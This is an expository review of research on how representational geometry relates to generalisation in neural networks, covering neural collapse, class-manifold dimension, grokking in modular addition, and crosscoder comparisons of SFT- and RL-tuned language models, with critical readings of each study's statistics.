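Neural collapse is a more extreme kind of compactness. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they had classified practically every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, each class shrank towards its average, and the averages became equally long, with an angle between any two of them given by

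cos θ = −1 / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120° at the centre. Ten classes have angles of about 96° and together span nine dimensions. The output weights also line up with the averages, so the network ends up choosing whichever class average is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues argued that this structure helps generalisation. They trained three architectures on each of seven datasets, and in 18 of the 21 combinations test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where a DenseNet's test accuracy fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. The comparison also favours the end of training, because for each combination they had tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest test error in the last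 epoch.

Other evidence weakens the link further. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that collapse also occurs with random labels, so it cannot show that a network generalises. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation, and that collapse on the training images can be counterproductive. Han and colleagues, as described earlier, prevented collapse without losing accuracy. According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024), real networks may not collapse completely, so the variation within classes could still differ between networks.

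Such differences could matter most for classes that the network never saw. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained networks with many different loss functions. Several improved ImageNet accuracy over the standard loss, but their representations were substantially worse for new tasks when the network's weights stayed fixed. Representations that separated the ImageNet classes more strongly gave higher ImageNet accuracy but were less useful for other tasks.

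### Networks that match on old classes and differ on new ones

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measures that use only the training classes to predict a network's performance on new ones. They trained five types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some at several depths. They trained 96 networks per architecture, using every combination of four learning rates, four levels of weight decay and three seeds with each of two optimisers, SGD and AdamW. All had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

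They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which are in CIFAR-10. The probe's test accuracy shows how much useful information the layer contains about classes the network was not trained on. Some networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 had very different probe accuracies.

To explain the difference, Chou and colleagues measured how easily a flat boundary can separate two classes. Imagine recording only N random weighted sums of a layer's units. If N is large, a boundary that separates the two clouds will usually still exist, and if N is too small, the clouds will overlap. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest N at which separation succeeds at least half the time. It satisfies

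N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, which is 2 when comparing a pair. D is the effective dimension of the class manifolds, and a larger D makes them harder to separate. R is the effective radius, the spread of a class relative to its centre. When R shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the bracket (1 + 1/R²) grows from 2 to 5, so separation needs fewer neurons. D and R are called "effective" because their calculation gives more weight to the points that most affect the boundary.

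Ψ, the effective utility, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. If D is 10 and R is 0.1, the formula without Ψ gives 20 / 101, or about 0.2 neurons. Separating even two single points takes at least one neuron, so Ψ can be no higher than about 0.2, and most of the compression did not make the classes easier to separate.

Across the CIFAR-10 networks, higher effective dimension and higher utility were associated with better accuracy on new classes. The participation ratio of individual classes was also a strong predictor. CIFAR-10 accuracy, sparsity and a measure of neural collapse were weaker or less consistent predictors. The results were similar when the new classes came from ImageNet and when the measures were computed from training images, so they cannot be explained by chance properties of the test images.

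Differences in learning rate and weight decay might explain the correlations between dimension and performance, because both settings varied within each architecture. Learning rate also varied among the 200 networks sorted by test error. The correlations therefore don't show that higher dimension causes better performance, though this matters little to someone choosing between finished networks.

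The comparison makes sense only among networks that already do about equally well on the old classes, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional class manifolds and generalise badly. The finding also does not extend to every kind of out-of-distribution data. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as images with added noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best, though not perfectly. Corruption leaves the classes unchanged, so specialising in those classes may not hurt a network's performance.

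### Two sets of weights for one architecture

The more practical test used networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained linear probes on both sets for nine other collections of images. One of the architectures, RegNet_Y 1.6GF, gave these results:

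| | Older weights | Newer weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.95% | 80.88% |
| Probe accuracy, breeds of pet | 92.30% | 93.13% |
| Probe accuracy, flowers | 87.46% | 79.46% |
| Probe accuracy, models of car | 53.89% | 40.58% |
| Probe accuracy, types of aircraft | 42.75% | 25.86% |

The published table leaves out the radius. If it were 1 for both sets of weights, N_crit would be 2 × 11.06 / (0.933 × 2), or 11.9, for the older weights and 9.5 for the newer ones. The newer weights would then separate ImageNet classes with about 20% fewer neurons, in line with their higher ImageNet accuracy. Yet the older weights did better on eight of the nine new collections, by up to 17 points.

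Chou and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule for predicting which of two sets of weights will do better on new classes. The rule picks the set with clearly higher effective dimension and clearly higher utility, and makes no prediction if neither set is clearly higher on both. It was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). They report a corresponding figure of 37.22% for ImageNet accuracy.

These totals don't quite match the text, which reports predictions for 15 architectures, 14 favouring the older weights and one the newer. With nine collections each, that would make 135 comparisons. The table lists only 14 architectures, 13 favouring the older weights and one the newer, which gives 126.

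The figure for ImageNet accuracy seems to come from a different set of comparisons, because it equals 67 out of 180, the number for all 20 architectures. In the 126 comparisons where the geometric rule made a prediction, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40, or 32%.

However, ImageNet accuracy is an easy baseline to beat, because it always favours the newer weights, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The geometric rule differs from always choosing the older weights for only one architecture, a Wide ResNet. There it favours the newer weights on all nine collections and is right on eight, which gives it a net advantage of seven comparisons.

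The results for the six architectures without a prediction are more encouraging. If the 37.22% does cover all 20 architectures, the newer weights did better in 27 of the 54 comparisons for these six. So the older weights did better in most comparisons where they had clearly higher dimension and utility, and the two sets were about even where the geometry did not support a clear prediction.

### How independent the comparisons are

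The 126 comparisons are far from 126 separate tests. All nine results for an architecture depend on the same two sets of weights, and more than half of the architectures belong to one family:

| Family | Architectures | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegNet | 8 | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3 | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| MobileNet, ResNet and Wide ResNet | 1 each | 22 of 27 (81%) |

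The RegNets probably share parts of a training recipe as well as a design. According to Chou and colleagues, the higher accuracy of the newer weights often comes from changes in the training recipe, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than certain of the correct label. A single change of this kind could have lowered the dimension and harmed performance on new classes in all eight RegNets, in which case they would be closer to one independent observation than to eight.

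The rule was mostly right in four of the five families. If each family counts once, coin flips would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The evidence may be even weaker than this suggests, since a Wide ResNet is a variant of a ResNet. The rule did worst on the transformers, which were absent from the CIFAR-10 experiments that produced it.

Chou and colleagues found the pattern in small networks before applying it to the public weights, which counts in its favour. But effective dimension and utility were not unusually good predictors among the pretrained networks. Other geometric measures, including participation ratio and neural collapse, scored between 62% and 76%, alone or in pairs. The rule's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind N_crit. A measure can help predict poor generalisation without causing it, as with the attention heads that Li and colleagues used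 to predict which rule a network follows.

The advantage of the older weights also depends on keeping the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, both versions reached similar accuracy, although the older version sometimes learned faster. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues had also found that the choice of loss function made little difference after full fine-tuning.

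### Fifty-two pretrained classifiers

A month earlier, Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Yadav compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%, and found that those that compressed their representations more were more accurate. The measure was

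compression score = ln(d_last / d_first)

where d_last and d_first are the participation ratios of the last and first layers, computed from images of all classes together. A negative score means that the last layer has fewer dimensions than the first. The correlation between this score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.65, or −0.71 after Yadav corrected for the number of parameters.

But the more accurate networks tended to have more dimensions in their last layers. The correlation between accuracy and d_last was +0.50, and +0.67 after the same correction. More accurate networks can still compress more if d_first rises with accuracy even faster than d_last. For example, a network that goes from 20 dimensions to 10 has a score of −0.69. One that goes from 100 to 20 has a score of −1.61, so it counts as compressing more although its last layer has twice as many dimensions. Much of the reported link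 between compression and accuracy may therefore come from the first layer, and what counts as the first layer differs between a convolutional network and a transformer.

Yadav also studied language models fine-tuned to judge whether reviews are positive or negative. Across eight models, the correlation between accuracy and d_last was −0.96, the reverse of the result for images. Neural collapse might explain the reversal, though Yadav does not test this. When C classes collapse completely, their centres span C − 1 dimensions, and the participation ratio of all the points is also C − 1. That is 1 for two classes and 999 for ImageNet's 1,000. The most accurate language model had a ratio of 1.27, and the least accurate had 4.43. Better classifiers might be approaching C − 1 from above with two classes and from below with 1,000.

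### Adding noise and removing dimensions

Yadav went beyond correlation by adding random noise to the last hidden layer of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy. Across the three networks and all noise levels, the two changes had a correlation of −0.94, which Yadav takes as evidence that the geometry causally affects accuracy.

The strongest noise had these effects:

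| Network | Participation ratio before noise | Increase | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | +219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 | +217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 10.0 | +666 | −75.7 points |

The DenseNet's results are so extreme that they must dominate the pooled correlation. In the ResNets, the participation ratio grew more than twentyfold but accuracy hardly changed. Yadav attributes the DenseNet's collapse to noise spreading through its many internal connections, but the noise entered at the last hidden layer, after those connections. The same amount of noise may instead have been larger relative to the DenseNet's activations.

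A more basic problem is that noise makes the cloud vary in more directions but also pushes individual points across the decision boundary, which is enough on its own to lower accuracy. Yadav repeated the experiment on the ResNet18 with four kinds of noise, but this does not separate the two effects, because more noise of any kind increases both. The strongest uniform noise and the strongest dropout both raised the participation ratio to about 51, yet accuracy fell by 0.43 points with one and 0.86 with the other. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on more than the dimension.

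The second intervention used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the activations vary most. Keeping nine directions changed accuracy by at most 0.15 points in any of the three networks, while keeping eight lowered it by 2.1 to 3.2 points. Neural collapse would predict a drop below nine directions, since ten equally spaced class centres need nine dimensions.

Yadav describes this as improving the geometry, but accuracy stayed the same. The experiment shows that the network can classify its ten training classes without the other directions. It doesn't show that fewer dimensions help, or that the discarded directions would be useless for new classes.

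### Does compression help?

The studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure | Tested on | Networks that did better had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, all classes together | Old classes | Lower dimension |
| Yadav | Participation ratio of last layer, all classes together | Old classes | Higher dimension |
| Yadav | Last layer relative to first | Old classes | More compression |
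| Chou and colleagues | Effective dimension, pairs of classes | New classes | Higher dimension |

The first two rows need not conflict, because a surface with few intrinsic dimensions can still curve through many directions. In one VGG network, Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 straight directions. The two studies also covered different networks, so there is no reason to expect their results to have the same sign.

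The 2026 studies by Yadav and by Chou and colleagues are also compatible. Yadav measured the participation ratio across all classes together, so it includes the distances between class centres. A network whose 1,000 classes had each shrunk to a point could have a ratio as high as 999, even though each class manifold would have zero dimensions. Yadav's result therefore does not show whether the individual classes of accurate networks are compressed. Yadav also tried to predict accuracy on classes the networks had learned, and for such classes Chou and colleagues, too, expect a low dimension to make separation easier.

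The effect of compression on new classes probably depends on what the network discards. A network that learned to put many car models in one class may have erased the differences needed to tell them apart. It is less likely to have erased the differences between pet breeds, because ImageNet already has separate classes for many dog breeds. Consistent with this, the older, usually less compressed weights did better on cars for 11 of the 14 architectures but on pets for only three.

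This might also explain why experiments that encourage collapse disagree. In *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), a loss that encourages collapse gave the best accuracy on seven of eight new datasets, with an average relative improvement of 5.5% over the standard loss. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found the opposite for losses that separate classes more strongly. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, at least for networks trained without labels and then given a few examples of each new class. It links success to low variation within classes, but only along the directions that separate them. On this view, total compression is too crude a measure. But the directions that matter depend on the new classes, so nobody can measure them from the old classes alone.

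## Versions of one network: before and after it generalises, and after different fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far are between separately trained networks. Another approach is to compare saved copies of one network from different points in its training. The copies have the same architecture and initial weights, so neither of these can explain a difference between the copies. There is also little need to match units, because each unit in the late copy developed from the unit in the same position in the early one. Fine-tuning one pretrained model in two different ways offers a weaker form of these advantages, because the two models start from identical weights but can drift apart.

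The drawback is that much changes during training, and many quantities will rise along with test accuracy without being related to it. Knowing what the network is computing helps, and researchers know this for one small task.

### Addition on a circle

In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, then starts to generalise after much more training. Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network does once it generalises.

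Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to do addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

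The trained network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a full turn. At frequency 14, the number 60 lies 0.434 of a turn from the start (60 × 14 / 113 is 7.434, and whole turns do not count), and 70 lies at 0.673. Adding the two angles gives 1.106 turns, which is the same position as 0.106, where 17 lies. Because positions repeat every 113 numbers, adding the angles also does the subtraction of 113 that turns 130 into 17.

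The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines, where w = 2πk/113. It then gives every candidate answer c a score (its logit) of

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over a few "key frequencies" and αₖ is the weight of each. The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer, whatever the frequency.

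The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, with all five weighted equally, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

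Frequency 14 alone can hardly tell 17 from 25, because eight steps at that frequency come to almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies separate them. (The real network weights frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as heavily as the other three.)

The evidence that the network computes this is unusually strong. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency) through which the last hidden layer acts on the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally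 likely.

### Progress that the test loss does not reveal

Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, so they could look for it in earlier copies of the same network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the jump in accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the circular algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones hardly affects a network that memorises, but it greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the algorithm.

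| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | training falls, test stays high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | both flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | test drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Copies saved at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 have about equally high test error, but the later one already contains most of the mechanism that will solve the task. Its memorised answers presumably still interfere on new pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes cleanup in individual units. One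 frequency comes to dominate each unit, and the test loss drops as weight decay prunes the other frequencies.

These measures depend on the key frequencies, which researchers can identify only after training. Another seed may lead to different frequencies, so nobody could have computed restricted loss at epoch 5,000 while the run was still in progress. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work for one small task.

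### Why the generalising circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network would still change after its training accuracy reaches 100%. They describe a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training pairs and one that generalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. Training pushes the scores up, because more confident right answers lower the loss, and weight decay pushes the weights down.

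Suppose both circuits can give the right answers a score of 10, but the memorising circuit needs a weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of 30 and the generalising circuit needs only 20. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to half the squared norm, so it is 450 units for the memorising circuit and 200 for the generalising one. Switching to the generalising circuit therefore lowers the total loss without changing any training answer. Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorising one. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits were learned equally fast, and generalisation never occurred when the generalising circuit was less efficient than the memorising one.

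The argument can be tested by varying the amount of training data. The memorising circuit has to store each additional training pair, so it needs larger weights, while the generalising circuit already handles the new pair. In the example, the memorising circuit's norm might be 15 with very little data and 40 with a lot, while the generalising circuit's norm stays at 20. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. To check this, Varma and colleagues measured memorisation alone in networks trained on random labels, and generalisation alone in networks whose scores came almost entirely from the circular algorithm. More data raised the norm needed for a given score in the first group and made no difference in the second.

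Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict a behaviour that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. If a network that generalises continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero around a particular subset size. That size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted, because weight decay affects how fast the change happens but not which circuit is more efficient. Ordinary forgetting, in which new examples displace old ones, would not explain this, since the researchers only removed examples.

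Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the trained network's output. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy. This is the weakest of the results, because the theory allowed for such runs without requiring them, and many other runs paused at intermediate accuracy before generalising fully. Efficiency also varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. The efficiency claim is therefore about typical circuits, and a single pair of networks that contradicted it would not refute it.

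### Where the two-circuit picture strains

Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to favour small weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a result that is harder for their account to explain. After very long training without weight decay, networks that had grokked lost their ability to generalise on the original dataset, so a smaller dataset cannot have caused the loss. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that several mechanisms may coexist in different settings.

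The delay is not inevitable either. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime. They compared the time each size took to generalise with the time it took to memorise an equally large set of random labels. Memorisation time followed

epochs ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the labels would fill. It takes about 37 epochs when f is 0.1 and about 3,100 when f is 0.5. Small models therefore memorise slowly, and many of them generalised with no delay, although they had enough capacity to memorise. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became the faster of the two. Some networks, then, never have a memorising stage with which to compare the final one.

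A network can use some of the same parts to memorise and to generalise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sums even for those examples, and it started to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000. For these examples, decoding the trained network's second-layer activations gave the correct first digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised wrong digit in about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network seems to work out the correct sum first and then override it. In a second task, on relations between people, erasing an intermediate result that the network needs for reasoning also damaged its memorised answers. Memorising a few exceptions here depends on the generalising circuit, so the network is poorly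 described as choosing between two competing circuits. That description may still fit modular addition, where the network memorises before it can generalise.

### Two-step questions

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the account in a different way, with a more language-like task. It builds on an earlier experiment with questions that combine two facts. If a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to answer when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the "bridge" between the two facts.

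The earlier study, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), attributed grokking on this task to efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store the answer to every two-step question. A generalising circuit needs only the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of the facts it uses for the second step. It therefore never stores more than twice the number of facts, however many questions the training set contains.

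He and colleagues used 40,000 facts, 20 about each of 2,000 invented entities. They trained the network on every fact individually, but left 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step training questions. They then tested whether the network could combine these 2,000 facts. They used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly because standard transformers struggle with this task. Repeating the layers makes a fact stored once available for both steps.

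The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the researchers began to be able to decode the bridge from its middle layers for the held-out combinations. The network answered reliably only after about a million steps. A second network also received two-step questions that paired each held-out fact with a familiar one. It answered the test questions within 300,000 steps, with no long delay, and every correct answer again came with the right bridge in the middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same reasoning path, and that grokking only connects the remaining facts to an existing path.

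This is mostly consistent with Nanda and colleagues, who found a generalising mechanism in the late network that was missing in the early one, because "non-grokked" has a different meaning here. It describes a finished network that generalises well and got there sooner because it had more helpful data, rather than an early copy of the grokked network. The claim about early training is still relevant to the older picture. If the path exists early for familiar facts, the long delay is the time it takes to extend it, and no new kind of reasoning has to replace memorisation at the end. In modular addition, the circuit also forms long before test accuracy jumps.

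Finding the same bridge in the middle layers of two networks shows that they share an intermediate result. It doesn't establish that they follow an "identical" path, because they might compute or use that result differently.

A third network received extra questions only for held-out facts in the second position. Its test accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but it answered correctly without recovering the right bridge. He and colleagues then taught all the networks 2,000 new facts. Those that had recovered the bridge could immediately combine a new fact in the first position with an old one in the second, but could not use a new fact in the second position. The third network couldn't combine new and old facts at all. Before the new facts were taught, only the bridge missing from its internal representations had distinguished it from a network that had grokked normally.

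### Two ways to fine-tune a language model

Large language models fine-tuned from the same starting point can also be compared. Developers commonly fine-tune a pretrained base model for reasoning in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict existing solutions word by word, often ones written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own solutions, and training makes those with correct final answers more likely.

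A widely used form of RL, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try each problem several times. Each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and training weights it by

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Problems that the model always or never solves have no effect, because all the scores equal the average.

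Several studies had found that models trained by RL on mathematics also improve on other subjects, while SFT models often get worse at them. The slogan for this was that SFT memorises and RL generalises. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the reason inside the models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, two base models, by each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems for one epoch. The SFT models copied correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

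| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, science (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science (SciQ) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |

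On CommonsenseQA, RL raised the smaller model from chance to 50.5%. The larger model gained nothing from RL, and the 46-point gap between its RL and SFT versions arose entirely because SFT made it worse.

### A shared dictionary of features

Comparing these models unit by unit is still unreliable, since fine-tuning can change what a unit does. Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a small extra network that describes the activations of two or more models with one common list of features. For each piece of text, it reads one layer's activations in both models, a_base and a_tuned, and calculates how strongly every feature is present:

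f = ReLU(E_base a_base + E_tuned a_tuned + b)

It then tries to rebuild each model's activations from the same f, using a separate matrix for each model:

a_base ≈ D_base f + c_base, a_tuned ≈ D_tuned f + c_tuned

Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to make the reconstructions accurate. It also adds a penalty for every active feature, so that only a few are active at a time, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The penalty is

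β Σₖ fₖ (‖dₖ,base‖ + ‖dₖ,tuned‖)

where dₖ is the column of D that belongs to feature k, the pattern that the feature adds to that model's activations, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The sizes of these two patterns show which model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues divide the size in the tuned model by the sum of both sizes. A feature with a size of 1 in both models scores 0.5 and is shared. A score near 1 means that only the tuned model uses the feature, and a score near 0 means that only the base model does. Shi and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, because separately trained crosscoders have unrelated lists of features. A feature with sizes of 0.2, 1.6 and 0.2 in these three models has shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it belongs mainly to the SFT model.

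### Which features differed

Most features were shared between each tuned model and its base. The SFT models had many features with scores above 0.8 and some found only in the base model, as if SFT had added new features and dropped old ones. The RL models had few of either kind. The crosscoder for all three models gave the same result, and the pattern also appeared in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

The number of SFT-only features is probably too high. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that most features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were artefacts of this kind of penalty. Since the penalty depends on the size of the patterns, training can reduce it slightly by shrinking a weak pattern to zero, and the feature then looks exclusive to the other model. Directly limiting the number of active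 features avoids much of the problem, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does so for this reason. The contrast between SFT and RL may still hold, because Shi and colleagues applied the same penalty to both. But a model that has moved further from its base has more unequal patterns that the penalty can shrink, so the artefact could exaggerate a real difference.

Shi and colleagues also tracked how the features changed, using five copies of each model saved during training. For each copy, they trained a crosscoder on it and the base model, then listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Successive lists overlapped heavily under SFT but had almost nothing in common under RL until late in training. They interpret this as SFT settling early on a fixed set of features while RL keeps searching.

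A simpler explanation is that small errors reordered the lists. The RL models differed little from the base, so the features at the top of their lists led by small margins, and such close rankings are easily changed, just as chance can change the ranking of networks with nearly equal test error. Each copy also had its own crosscoder, which makes the lists hard to match, as Shi and colleagues warn. Training a second crosscoder on the same copy would show how much of the difference between the lists comes from the method.

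### Switching features off and on

To find features that matter for generalisation, Shi and colleagues took five non-mathematical tests and selected the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on these questions in all five tests. This left 50 features for the Qwen3 model and 16 for the Qwen2.5 model.

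They then set these features to zero in the RL model, and in a separate experiment fixed them at a high value in the base model. The table gives the share of the selected questions on which the answer became wrong or right:

| Test | Qwen3-4B: RL model now wrong | Qwen3-4B: base now right | Qwen2.5-7B: RL model now wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: base now right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
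| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA (not used for selection) | 24.5% | 23.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| PIQA (not used for selection) | 17.6% | 28.2% | 11.8% | 32.9% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a compact set of features controls generalisation across tasks, but their results support a weaker claim. On the selected questions, the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Most of these tests offer four options, so a base model that began answering at random would get about a quarter of the questions right, or half on PIQA, which has two options. Several of the gains are no larger than this, and only a few, such as the 55.6% on SciQ, are much larger.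 Shi and colleagues don't report the effect of changing an equal number of other features, or results on questions that the base model already answered correctly. Either test would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they chose.

Without the features, the RL models also kept more than half of their correct answers on every test, so the features are not strictly necessary. The experiment compares RL with the base model and does not test whether the SFT models lack these features, which it would need to do to explain why they perform worse.

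### SFT that generalises

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as controlled. Both kinds of training used the same base model and problems, but much else differed. The SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. The SFT models learned from another model's text, while the RL models learned from their own. The RL models also made eight attempts at each problem, about 376,000 in all. Other studies have varied some of these conditions, and the slogan has not held up well.

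One condition is how long training lasts. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the usual result by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on 20,480 long mathematical solutions. Mathematics improved a lot, while other abilities improved little or declined. When they continued for eight epochs, performance on several other subjects dipped, recovered and then rose above that of the base model. They also compared three schedules of 640 steps each:

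| Training | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 solutions, once, small batches | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 solutions, eight times, small batches | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 solutions, eight times, large batches | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Repetition improved performance on other subjects, although one might expect it to encourage memorising. Shi and colleagues trained for one epoch, so they may have examined their SFT models during the dip. Longer training might not have helped those models, though, because Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little or got worse. They also found that SFT on long solutions made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. When trained on a collection of lower-quality solutions, the same 14-billion-parameter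 model fell to 38.4% in science and 20.4% in programming. These experiments show that SFT can generalise, but not that it does so as well as RL.

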